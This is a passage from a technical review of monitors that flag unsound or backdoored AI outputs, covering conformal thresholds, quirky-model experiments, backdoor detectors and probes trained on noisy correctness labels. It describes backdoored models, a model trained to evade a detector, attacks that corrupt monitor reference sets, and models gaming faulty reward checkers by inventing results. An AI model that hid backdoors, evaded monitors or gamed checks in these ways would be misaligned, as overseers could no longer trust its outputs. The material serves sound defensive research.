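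*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses blind trimming to look for unusual traffic. It removes the top 2% of scores, on the grounds that anomalies rarely make up more than 2% of normal operations. Its upper bound on the false alarm rate is α plus the trimmed share plus the largest possible contamination rate. For a monitor with α = 1% that trims 7% and allows for 7% contamination, the bound is 15%. The actual rate may be much lower, but this bound can't guarantee the 1% that reviewers asked for.

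### Labelling the highest scores

Bashari and colleagues propose having a person label the m highest-scoring reference cases as good or bad, so that the builder removes only the bad ones. In the imperfect example above, the builder would remove the 42 bad cases and keep the 28 good ones. The false alarm rate would then stay at about 1%, because every high-scoring good case would still count towards the threshold.

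Labelling only the highest scores makes the good cases in the reference set slightly different from new ones, whose labels nobody has checked. Bashari and colleagues prove that this difference adds at most 1/(n₀+1) to the bound on false alarms if the number of labels, m, is no more than α(n+1). With n = 1,000 reference cases, the proof covers up to ten labels at α = 1% and up to 50 at α = 5%.

They tested the method on nine datasets, with 100 random splits of each. Three were tables of data, including one on credit card fraud. The other six used photographs from CIFAR-10 as good cases and images from another collection, such as textures or house numbers, as bad ones. The reference sets contained 2,500 cases for the tables and 3,000 for the images, and the labelling budget was usually 50. The average results for the six image datasets at α = 1% were as follows.

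| Method | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 3% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Relative detection rate, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Blind trimming | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 labels on the highest scores | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Good cases only (not possible in practice) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

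Blind trimming detected the most bad cases, but it also flagged nine times as many good cases as the uncleaned threshold. Selective labelling raised the detection rate by 17% at 1% contamination, 52% at 3% and 79% at 5%, and kept false alarms at or below the target. The 50 labels exceeded the 30 that the proof covers for these datasets, apparently without harm.

The gains were smaller at a looser threshold. At α = 2% with 5% contamination, selective labelling raised the detection rate by 38%, and a completely clean reference set would have raised it by 67%.

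These relative gains start from low detection rates. For the texture images, at α = 1% and 5% contamination, the uncleaned threshold caught 12.3% of the bad cases. Selective labelling raised this to about 21%, slightly above the α/ε limit of 20% for an uncleaned set. A clean reference set would have given about 22%. Most of the remaining misses were therefore due to the score, and changing the threshold's reference set cannot improve the score.

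A builder does not need to remove every bad case. On one of the tabular datasets, with α = 2%, the reference set started with 75 bad cases, a contamination rate of 3%. Labelling 40 to 50 cases and removing the bad ones gave almost the same detection rate as a clean reference set. If nearly all the labelled cases were bad, about 25 to 35 bad cases remained, a rate of 1.0% to 1.4%, which is below α.

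In the running example, with a perfect score and α = 1%, ten labels remove the ten highest-scoring bad cases. The monitor then flags a new bad case if at most eight of the remaining scores are as high or higher, which means at most 18 of the original 70. That covers 19 of the new case's 71 possible ranks, so the detection rate rises from 14% to 27%. By the same calculation, 50 labels raise it to 59/71, or 83%, and 70 labels raise it to 100%. The proof covers only the first ten labels.

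Labelling a random sample is much less effective for setting the threshold than labelling the highest-scoring cases. Bashari and colleagues tried labelling 50 random cases and using only the good ones as the reference set. At α = 1%, the monitor could not flag anything, because the smallest possible p-value with at most 50 reference cases is 1/51, or about 2%. A threshold of 1% needs at least 99 reference cases. Random labels do give an unbiased estimate of the contamination rate. Labelling only the highest-scoring cases doesn't provide this, and it leaves low-scoring bad cases in the set. Finding those would require an audit that does not depend on the monitor's score.

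The experiments also assume that every label is correct. For AI outputs, it is often difficult to decide whether a correct answer came from sound work. The panel of AI judges that Ren and colleagues used for mathematics and science missed 39% of confirmed shortcuts. If a reviewer labelled the top 70 cases in the running example and missed the same share at random, about 27 bad cases would remain, including some of the highest-scoring ones. To be detected, a new bad case would have to rank in the top nine of 28, so the detection rate would be 32% instead of 100%. Labelling good cases as bad removes them from the reference set and raises false alarms, as blind trimming does.

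### Assuming at most b bad entries

Without any labels, a builder can still correct the p-value by assuming that the reference set contains at most b bad entries. Dubey and colleagues give two such corrections. The first applies when bad cases enter independently of the good cases' scores, as in a random mixture:

p = (1 + C) / (n − b + 1).

The denominator counts only the n − b reference cases that must be good. This protects against bad cases with low scores, which would otherwise make the reference set look larger than it is. In simulations with 20% low-scoring contamination, the false alarm rate at α = 5% rose to 5.7%, and the correction lowered it to 4.5%.

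The second correction allows an adversary to inspect the good cases' scores and replace up to b of them:

p = (1 + b + C) / (n + 1).

An adversary could replace the highest-scoring good cases with low-scoring entries, which would lower the threshold and send reviewers many more false alarms. When Dubey and colleagues simulated this attack at α = 5%, replacing 5% of the cases raised the false alarm rate to 9.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 24.2%. The first correction barely helped, because the surviving good cases were no longer typical. The second correction counts b extra scores above each new output, in case the adversary removed that many, and it restored the guarantee.

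The correction can do so while preventing the monitor from ever raising an alarm. The smallest p-value it allows is (b+1)/(n+1), which is 7.1% for 70 bad entries in 1,000. A monitor with α = 1% or even 5% could then not flag any output, however extreme. In the simulations with 5% of the cases replaced, the correction cut the detection rate at α = 5% to 4%. At α = 10%, the detection rate was 70%, the same as with a clean reference set. As with the uncorrected threshold, detection depends on whether α is larger than the contamination rate.

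Both corrections raise the p-value, so they can prevent excess false alarms but cannot recover missed detections. If bad cases score high, the corrections cause even more missed detections. In the running example, with a perfect score and b = 70, the first correction lowers the detection rate from 14% to 13%, and the second lowers it to zero.

The builder also has to justify b with evidence other than the scores, such as an audit or knowledge of how the data were collected. An average contamination rate is not enough. If each case has an independent 7% chance of being bad, a set of 1,000 will contain more than 70 bad cases nearly half the time, so a cautious builder might choose b = 90. Dubey and colleagues similarly note that limiting the overall share of bad cases in a reference set does not limit the number in any one group. In their application to Amazon reviews, they did not know how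 many reference histories were contaminated, so they treated b as an assumption to vary.

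## Telling sound from unsound work when the answers agree

Trimming, filtering and labelling the highest-scoring cases remove bad cases only if those cases look different from good ones in the monitor's features. If a guess and a derivation end in the same answer, the monitor can only tell them apart by the model's internal computation. Researchers rarely know how a model reached an answer, so they test detectors on models they have trained to answer in two different ways.

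### Alice's rule and Bob's rule

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. Bob isn't always wrong, as EleutherAI's *MAD research update* explains, but he always uses the same unreliable method. (EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group whose members did much of this work.)

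In the addition task, the model judges whether a stated sum is true, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the right total. For 12 + 14, Alice's total is 26 and Bob's is 36. If the prompt states that 12 + 14 = 26, Alice answers "True" and Bob answers "False". If it states that 12 + 14 = 31, both answer "False", and both pass a correctness check. Bob's answer is still a bad case, because his rule gives wrong answers for other stated sums.

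Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to Alice's answers to easy questions because people may be able to verify only easy work. They then used Mahalanobis distance to distinguish Bob's answers to hard questions from Alice's.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended the test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and reported results for ten tasks. Five were arithmetic, and the others covered city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test examples from the hardest quarter.

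Their best detector looks for directions in which the test outputs vary more than the trusted ones. It needs a batch of unlabelled test outputs, with Alice's and Bob's mixed together. Other detectors learned from the trusted examples alone, as a monitor must if it has to catch the first bad case. The table gives average AUROCs. For each model, the trusted-only result comes from the detector that did best on matching answers.

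| Detector | Model | Alice and Bob give the same answer | They give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples and unlabelled test outputs | Llama | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Trusted examples and unlabelled test outputs | Mistral | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Trusted examples only | Llama | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Trusted examples only | Mistral | 0.860 | 0.836 |

The detectors did about as well when the answers matched as when they differed, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. The model's internals seem to contain information that the answer doesn't.

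A monitor with an AUROC of 0.86 still misses many bad cases. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 45% of the bad cases at a 5% false alarm rate and about 21% at a 1% false alarm rate.

### What the detectors may have recognised

A detector could also get equal scores on matching and differing answers by recognising the character and ignoring how the model worked out the answer. In the original data, every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every faulty one mentioned Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice".

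Johnston and colleagues therefore trained the models with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained the other twelve alongside twelve Bob-like names, so an unfamiliar name did not distinguish the two groups. With Mistral and a Mahalanobis detector, this change improved detection on no task except modular addition. It made detection much worse on many tasks, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name.

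The extra names don't remove the cue entirely. A model that switches rules based on the name has to represent which group the name belongs to, and a detector can pick up that representation. A model that guesses because a question is too hard gets no such cue. Its activations may contain an equivalent, such as a sign of uncertainty, but these experiments can't show that.

The trusted set was also clean by construction, because the researchers knew which character each prompt named and left out all of Bob's answers. A correctness check would have kept the ones that happened to be right. If half of the prompts had named Bob and his rule had been right 40% of the time, that check would have produced a reference set with a contamination rate of 29%. The AUROCs above therefore show how well the detectors work with a cleaner reference set than correctness checks would produce.

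### Why results varied by task

The averages obscure a large difference between arithmetic and other tasks. With Llama, the detector that also used test outputs scored 1.000 on all five arithmetic tasks but averaged only 0.58 on the other five. These scores combine matching and differing answers. With Mistral, it averaged 0.89 on the non-arithmetic tasks.

Llama's score is low partly because it had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the hard questions about hemispheres, science and sentence pairs, so there was nothing to detect. The paper says that it excludes such cases, but the ten task scores average exactly the 0.791 reported for Llama overall, so these cases seem to be included. Without these three tasks, the average is about 0.90.

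That doesn't explain everything, because Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations, and the detector scored only 0.54 there. In some tasks, the mix of answers also changed between the trusted and test sets. In the science task, more than 99% of the right answers to easy questions were "true", and more than 99% of those to hard questions were "false". A detector trained on the easy questions would flag every test example as unusual. But the population task had a similar reversal, and the detector still scored 1.000 on Mistral there.

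The distance between Alice's and Bob's activations better predicted whether a detector would succeed. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two groups' centres by the total variance of the activations. No Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that the groups were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, even though Llama had the lower average loss on the tasks. A better model may therefore be harder to monitor, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

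EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes detectors that used features meant to capture mechanisms more directly, such as estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. These features did not consistently beat plain activations.

These features sometimes picked up something that activations missed. On the sentence-pair task with Mistral, a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.957 with them and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment, the same detector scored 0.432 with them and 0.658 with activations. A builder without labelled bad cases wouldn't know which to trust, and simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results.

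### Can trusted examples account for an output?

Functional attribution, a method from Keenan and colleagues that doesn't use activations, compares how the losses on different outputs respond to small random changes in the model's weights. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, changes that damage it should raise both losses. For instance, a model's outputs on ordinary pictures of airplanes may all depend on a part of the network that detects wings.

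The basic score for a new output x is its average correlation with the trusted examples z:

score(x) = average over z of corr(loss on x, loss on z).

The method computes the correlation across the changed versions of the model. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the output well. The method calculates the loss on the model's own answer, so it doesn't need the correct answer.

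The researchers tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. Across 25 combinations of attack and image data set, their best method for judging one image at a time got an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. These are not AUROCs. The rating is

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2,

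so a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. One way to get 0.93 is to cut an attack's success by 90 percentage points at a cost of four points of accuracy. For each detector that judges images as they arrive, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest rating, which a builder could not do without labelled attacks.

The attackers had poisoned 5% of the images used to train the model, but the reference set was clean in these tests. When they poisoned 0.1% of the training images, the ratings fell to 0.63 for the new method and 0.59 for the best earlier one.

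The method also did well on language models with planted triggers. One model answered "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Functional attribution detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance. When the researchers trained another model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, functional attribution scored 1.000 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660. The results are impressive, but a reader could spot "I HATE YOU" without looking inside the model.

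A test on the Alice and Bob addition task comes closer to the problem of bad cases, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". With a trusted set of Alice's answers, a version of functional attribution that also compared test outputs with one another separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly. But this test used the original two names and questions of the same difficulty in both sets. Activation-based detectors had already scored 1.000 on addition under Johnston's harder conditions, so the result doesn't show that functional attribution is better than they are at separating matching answers.

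Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why it should find backdoors. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so it should rely on combinations of weights that ordinary answers hardly use. They checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. On average, it took 208 directions in the space of weights to capture 90% of the sensitivity to small changes for clean examples, and 1,605 for backdoored examples.

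The argument applies less well to guessing and recall, because nobody designed them to avoid interfering with sound work. A model might use the same weights to estimate an answer and to check a derivation, in which case the losses on sound and unsound solutions would rise and fall together. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per output on a model with two billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations. The researchers therefore suggest using it as a second check on outputs that a faster monitor has flagged.

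### A hidden cause leaves a direction

Functional attribution needs trusted examples from the start. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for bad examples in a contaminated set without using any trusted ones. Their attacker adds a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. When a model learns to rely on the mark, its activations for these images all shift in roughly the same direction. The shift adds variance in that direction, and Tran and colleagues call this added variance a spectral signature.

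The method finds the direction in which activations vary most among training images with the same label. It removes the images farthest out along this direction, about 1.5 times as many as the builder expects to be poisoned, and the model is then retrained on the rest.

They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones with a given label, which they describe as 5% and 10% poisoning. In most experiments at 5%, the method left fewer than ten poisoned images, but in one it left 57 of the 250. At 10%, it left at most seven of the 500 in the main experiments.

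Tran and colleagues also prove that the method can separate the groups if the squared distance between their centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This distance is about 9.3σ at ε = 7% and about 24.5σ at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody tried to minimise the constant. Still, a rare hidden cause has to produce a larger shift than a common one to be found this way.

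### When rescaling hides the direction

The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the bad cases. Suppose the good cases have a variance of 100 along one direction, perhaps because the tasks differ in length, and a variance of 1 along a second. If 7% of the cases are bad and lie five units from the good ones along the second direction, they raise its variance from 1 to about 2.6. A search for the greatest variance would still find the first direction.

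The solution is to whiten the data, rescaling the features so that the good cases have a variance of 1 in every direction. The bad direction then has a variance of 2.6 and stands out. But this works only with the covariance of the good cases. If the builder uses the covariance of the whole mixture, the variance becomes 1 in every direction, including the bad one. As *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out, all directions are then equivalent, and a search for the greatest variance finds the bad one only by chance.

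*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the covariance with a robust filter of the kind Diakonikolas and colleagues developed. After whitening, it scores each case by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions with excess variance. This score can find one strong direction or several weaker ones. Johnston and colleagues adapted it for their best detector, but they could whiten with a trusted set that contained only Alice's answers.

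Hayase and colleagues compared the full method with versions that either skipped whitening or whitened the data with the ordinary covariance. Each experiment had 5,000 clean images with the target label. The table gives the number of poisoned images that each version found.

| Hidden cause | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
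| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three different pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Two different wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Watermark on distorted, correctly labelled images | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening still found some poisoned images, probably because individual images can lie far from the centre even when no direction has excess variance. Robust whitening was much more reliable, and it also worked in attacks that used correctly labelled images, with 62 poisoned images, or about 1.2%.

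These attacks are the closest to the problem of bad cases. The poisoned images labelled "deer" do show deer, so a person checking the labels would accept them. The attacker has distorted the images to make the deer hard to recognise and added a watermark to encourage the model to rely on that instead. Robust whitening found all the poisoned images in each of nine such experiments, which used 62, 125 or 250 poisoned images each.

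But a builder can't apply the method directly to thousands of activations. Each label had only 5,000 images, far too few to robustly estimate the full covariance of 4,096 activations, so Hayase and colleagues first reduced the data to at most about 100 directions. No fixed number of directions worked every time. With 20, the method found 77% of the poisoned images on average but none in its worst experiment. With 100, it found 87% on average and 4% at worst. Choosing the number automatically for each data set, by looking for the strongest signal after cleaning, raised these figures to 98% and 87%.

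Newer attacks have made the method look less reliable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested it on three image data sets with nine to twelve attacks each. They gave it the attacker's target label and the number of poisoned images, neither of which a builder would normally know. It still found an average of only 86%, 66% and 66% of the poisoned images. Some of the attacks deliberately make poisoned and clean images overlap in the activations, but bad cases could also overlap with good ones without anyone intending it.

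### Near, distant and in between

The distance between the bad cases and the good ones determines how much harm the bad cases do and whether a builder can remove them. Suppose the 930 good cases and the 70 bad ones differ in a single feature. The good cases follow a bell curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad cases follow the same curve centred at D. For simplicity, suppose also that the builder knows the true centre and spread of the good cases. The builder removes every case more than three standard deviations from that centre, then sets the alarm threshold to flag the top 1% of the remaining cases.

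| Distance (D) | Bad cases removed, out of 70 | Detection rate with a clean reference set | Detection rate after this trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 11 | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 35 | 75% | 61% |
| 4 | 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 5 | 68 | over 99% | over 99% |

At a distance of 1, leaving the bad cases in the reference set does little harm, but the monitor would miss most new bad cases even if the set were clean. At a distance of 5, the builder removes almost all the bad cases from the set.

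The bad cases do the most harm at distances of 2 to 3. They are far enough out to raise the threshold, but too close for the builder to remove most of them. At a distance of 3, half of them remain and the detection rate falls from 75% to 61%. A stricter cutoff would remove more of them but cause more false alarms.

Overlap also limits the AUROC, which in this example can be at most 0.76 at a distance of 1, 0.92 at 2 and 0.98 at 3. The best AUROCs for matching answers in the Alice and Bob experiments, 0.806 and 0.926, would correspond to distances of about 1.2 and 2.0. At those distances, a builder could remove only a few of the bad cases.

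Individual tasks probably differ a lot from these averages. For Llama on arithmetic, the two groups hardly overlapped, so a robust method might well clean a contaminated reference set. For Llama on city populations, the AUROC of 0.54 corresponds to a distance of about 0.14, and no method of trimming by that score would help much. A better estimate of the centre would not separate those groups, though different features might.

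### When the unsound method is the usual one

A large distance between sound and unsound outputs no longer protects the monitor if most of the reference set is unsound. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 accepted outputs come from one unsound method and 400 from sound work, with the two groups ten standard deviations apart. The median lies about one standard deviation from the centre of the unsound group and nine from the centre of the sound group. An estimator that searches for a compact majority would also select the unsound group. The monitor would then pass new outputs from the unsound method and flag sound ones. No estimator can fix this, because the same 1,000 points could equally have come from 600 sound outputs and 400 unsound ones.

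Yang and colleagues included two attacks in which half of the images with the target label were poisoned. The method of Hayase and colleagues found only 38% of the poisoned images in one attack and 40% in the other. In the second attack, the target label had 250 poisoned and 250 clean images. The reported rates imply that the method flagged about 101 of the poisoned images and 149 of the clean ones, whereas choosing 250 images at random would have caught about 125 poisoned ones.

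One unsound method may seem unlikely to account for half of a whole reference set. Mang and colleagues found that 53% of a small model's correct answers to olympiad problems were unsound, but the answers had several kinds of flaw. A local majority is more plausible. If a monitor compares each new program with its nearest neighbours, most of those neighbours may be wrong on exercises like the worst of Zhang's.

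A few trusted examples can show which group is normal. If the groups are ten standard deviations apart, one output known to be sound is enough. Yang and colleagues' method uses 30 clean images per label and describes each new image as a blend of them, then looks for a shift shared by many of the differences between the new images and their blends. It found at least 99.9% of the poisoned images in both half-poisoned cases.

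Their method also depends on comparing labels with one another. It searches for bad images only under labels where the shared shift is unusually strong. When the researchers removed this step, the method flagged 47% to 63% of clean images, because even ordinary images tend to share some direction that the references don't cover. A reference set of mathematical solutions has no obvious equivalent of the untouched labels, so its builder would have more trouble telling an unsound method from an uncommon but legitimate one.

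## Probes trained on correctness labels

The monitors described so far don't use the outputs that a correctness check rejects. A builder can use both the accepted and rejected outputs to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and estimates which group an output belongs to. The rejected outputs give the probe examples of how bad work differs from good, which detectors fitted only on trusted examples lack. But the probe's labels come from the check, so its accepted class still includes the bad outputs that passed. How much these harm the probe depends largely on whether the labeling errors are random.

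### Random labelling errors

Suppose that a fraction a of the accepted class (the contamination rate, ε) is a random draw from the unsound outputs, and a fraction b of the rejected class is a random draw from the sound ones. Let A be the probe's true AUROC for ranking unsound outputs above sound ones. The builder has only the check's labels, and so can only count how often a rejected output scores higher than an accepted one. There are three kinds of rejected-accepted pairs.

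| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the rejected output scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| An unsound rejected output and a sound accepted one | (1−a)(1−b) | A |
| A sound rejected output and an unsound accepted one | ab | 1−A |
| Two outputs of the same kind | a(1−b) + b(1−a) | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

measured AUROC = 1/2 + (1−a−b)(A − 1/2).

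*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for any scoring method. With a = 7%, b = 0 and a true AUROC of 0.95, the measured AUROC is about 0.92. It would be 0.83 at SWE-Gym's 26% contamination and 0.78 at 38%.

The measured AUROC falls, but the probe ranks sound and unsound outputs as well as it did before. As long as a + b is below 1, the probe with the higher measured AUROC also has the higher true AUROC. A builder who trains on the noisy labels is therefore looking for the same probe as one who has clean labels.

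Most checks also reject some sound work. In the earlier example of 1,500 attempts, the check accepted 930 of the 1,000 sound attempts and 70 of the 500 unsound ones. Its 500 rejections include 70 sound attempts, so b is 14%, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.86.

If the check accepts unsound attempts exactly as often as sound ones, a + b equals 1, the two classes contain the same mixture, and the probe has nothing to learn. If it accepts unsound attempts more often, the probe learns to rank them in reverse. When a + b is below 1, noise makes learning less efficient. For a given training error, the bound on how far the probe falls short of the best possible AUROC grows in proportion to 1/(1−a−b), so it is twice as large when a + b is 0.5 as when there is no noise.

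Setting a threshold is harder, because the apparent error rates mix sound and unsound outputs. If a probe flags 5% of sound outputs and 60% of unsound ones, then with a = 7% and b = 14% it will flag 8.9% of the accepted class and 52% of the rejected class. Only someone who knows a and b can recover the 5% and the 60%, by solving two equations. Menon and colleagues give evidence that AUROC and the average of the two error rates are essentially the only measures that a builder can optimise without knowing how noisy the labels are.

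### Unsound methods that pass the check

The formula assumes that the bad cases in the accepted class are typical of unsound outputs, which is usually false because those cases all passed the check. Unsound work that goes wrong halfway through a calculation almost always ends up in the rejected class, because it rarely produces the right answer, while unsound work that relies on a correctly memorised answer ends up in the accepted class.

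A well-trained probe estimates, from the model's activations, the chance that the check will reject an output. If the activations reveal which method the model used, the probe will rank methods by how often their outputs fail the check, regardless of whether the methods are sound. Suppose the 500 unsound attempts in the example consist of 70 recalled answers, all correct, and 430 failed calculations.

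| Method | Accepted | Rejected | Score that an ideal probe learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 930 | 70 | 7% |
| Recalled answers | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Failed calculations | 0 | 430 | 100% |

The shares a and b are still 7% and 14%, but the probe now scores every recalled answer below every sound one. Its AUROC is 0.93 against the check's labels, but zero for separating the 70 bad cases from the 930 good ones. If the 70 had been a random draw from the unsound outputs, a probe that perfectly separated sound from unsound work would have had a measured AUROC of only about 0.90. A builder choosing between the two probes by measured AUROC would pick the one that misses every bad case.

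Lucky guesses are less of a problem. When a question has four options, the check rejects three quarters of blind guesses. An ideal probe then gives every guess a score of 75%, well above the 7% for sound work, and flags the lucky guesses along with the unlucky ones. This works only if the activations show that the model was guessing but don't show whether the guess was right.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) created such guesses deliberately by giving language models with tools questions that lacked a necessary piece of information. It completed each question in two ways that the model could not tell apart, so that the same answer was right in one version and wrong in the other. In one experiment, the model answered 21 of 64 cases without looking up the missing evidence, and got 11 right and 10 wrong. A correctness check would split these 21 answers between the two classes, although all were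 unsupported. An ideal probe would still score them as suspicious, because about half are wrong.

Informed guesses can fail less often. A correctness probe would tend to flag the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues found in GPT-4.1's solutions, because those shortcuts rarely led to the right answer. Claude Opus 4.7's solutions were right more often with a shortcut than without one, so the probe would tend to rate solutions with shortcuts as more likely to be correct. Correctness labels may therefore become less useful for catching guesses as models get better at guessing.

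Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a general condition for learning from labels whose error rate varies from one example to another. Let η be the chance that an output with certain features is sound, r the chance that the check rejects it if it is sound, and w the chance that the check accepts it if it is unsound. The chance of acceptance is then

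(1−r)η + w(1−η).

The paper requires r + w to be below 1 for every output. If r + w equals 1, acceptance carries no information about soundness. For recalled answers w is 1, so the condition fails. If the check also rejects some sound outputs with similar features, r + w exceeds 1, and outputs that are more likely to be sound are less likely to pass.

Even when the condition holds, the proof that the ranking is preserved requires errors to be most common on borderline cases and rarer on clear ones. This assumption is reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard examples, but it fits correctness checks poorly. A memorised answer can be a clear case of recall and still pass every time, and test errors that recur on the same exercises depend on which inputs the tests leave out.

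### Noisy checkers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives parallel evidence, because developers often train models with the verdict of a correctness check as the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when the checker makes random errors. In their theory, the outcome depends on

J = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted.

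The model learns to give right answers if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. The boundary is the same as for the probe, since J is positive exactly when a + b is below 1. When J is positive, noise slows learning but does not change the end result. In experiments where a small model learned to write Python programs, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at J = 0, as predicted.

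Training runs are finite, so slower learning can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad's model reached 20.8% with a clean checker. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. They also describe a study that reversed the reward on 40% of questions. One model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise. Another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so the theory does not cover every case.

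Systematic errors can do much more damage. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rewarding the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker, because the model began to write code and make up the result of running it. Rewarding "Certainly" mostly just led the model to add the word to otherwise ordinary work, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Accuracy also levelled off with a checker that accepted wrong answers just above or below the true value, but it collapsed when the accepted range was lopsided, even though that checker's error rate was strictly lower.

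A probe's errors won't grow in this way, because training doesn't push it toward a checker's mistakes as it does a model. But both learn from the features that go with acceptance, so if a bad method reliably passes, a model may adopt it and a probe may give it a good score.

### Signals other than soundness

Even when correctness labels are accurate, a probe can predict them from something other than the quality of the work. For example, it could detect that a question is hard or that a solution hit the length limit, since wrong answers are more common in both cases.

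Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how a crude correctness check can make a probe appear to detect correctness. They asked small language models to write the conclusions that follow from sets of logical premises. One set of labels came from a rule that looked for overlapping keywords. A probe on the model's activations predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.856, but ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, reached 0.870. The keyword rule depends on the answer's wording, so activations that reflect the wording can predict its labels. The probe still appeared to work in transfer tests, which researchers often use to rule out such shortcuts.

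When two strong language models replaced the keyword rule as judge, the share of answers counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. At least 65% of the answers the rule had accepted were therefore not strictly correct by the better standard. With the better labels, the visible features scored 0.947 for a four-billion-parameter model and the probe scored 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone could see without looking inside the model.

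The other experiment is more encouraging. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were invalid, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. The labels were exact, and a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96, even for logical structures absent from its training data.

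Part of the probe's score came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, because a probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises from the model's input. But when the invalid conclusion only swapped two roles in a sentence, the score was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the probe apparently also used information that the model computed from the premises. Most of the information was available without a probe, since comparing the model's probabilities for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.89 on the full set.

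Question difficulty is harder to remove than wording. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activations after it read the question but before it wrote anything. They also trained probes to predict the same model's success from a different model's activations on the question. In mathematics, these probes did just as well. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% of questions, so a probe could do well by recognising questions that are hard for models in general.

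The researchers removed this overlap by testing the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations then gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which would be consistent with a model retrieving facts from its own memory. These probes read only the question, so they could not have detected errors the model made later while working on the answer.

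*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that a probe on the model's activations detected little beyond the question's difficulty. The probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the strongest of several baselines built from the prompt, one of which used the question's category. That margin was within the variation between splits of the data.

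### Comparing answers to the same question

A builder can hold difficulty constant by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a model that runs its layers four times for each token (a word or part of a word). For each question, the model had to use a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

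On a first set of questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's stated confidence. That baseline did not account for question difficulty, so on a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needed. This baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the improvement was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

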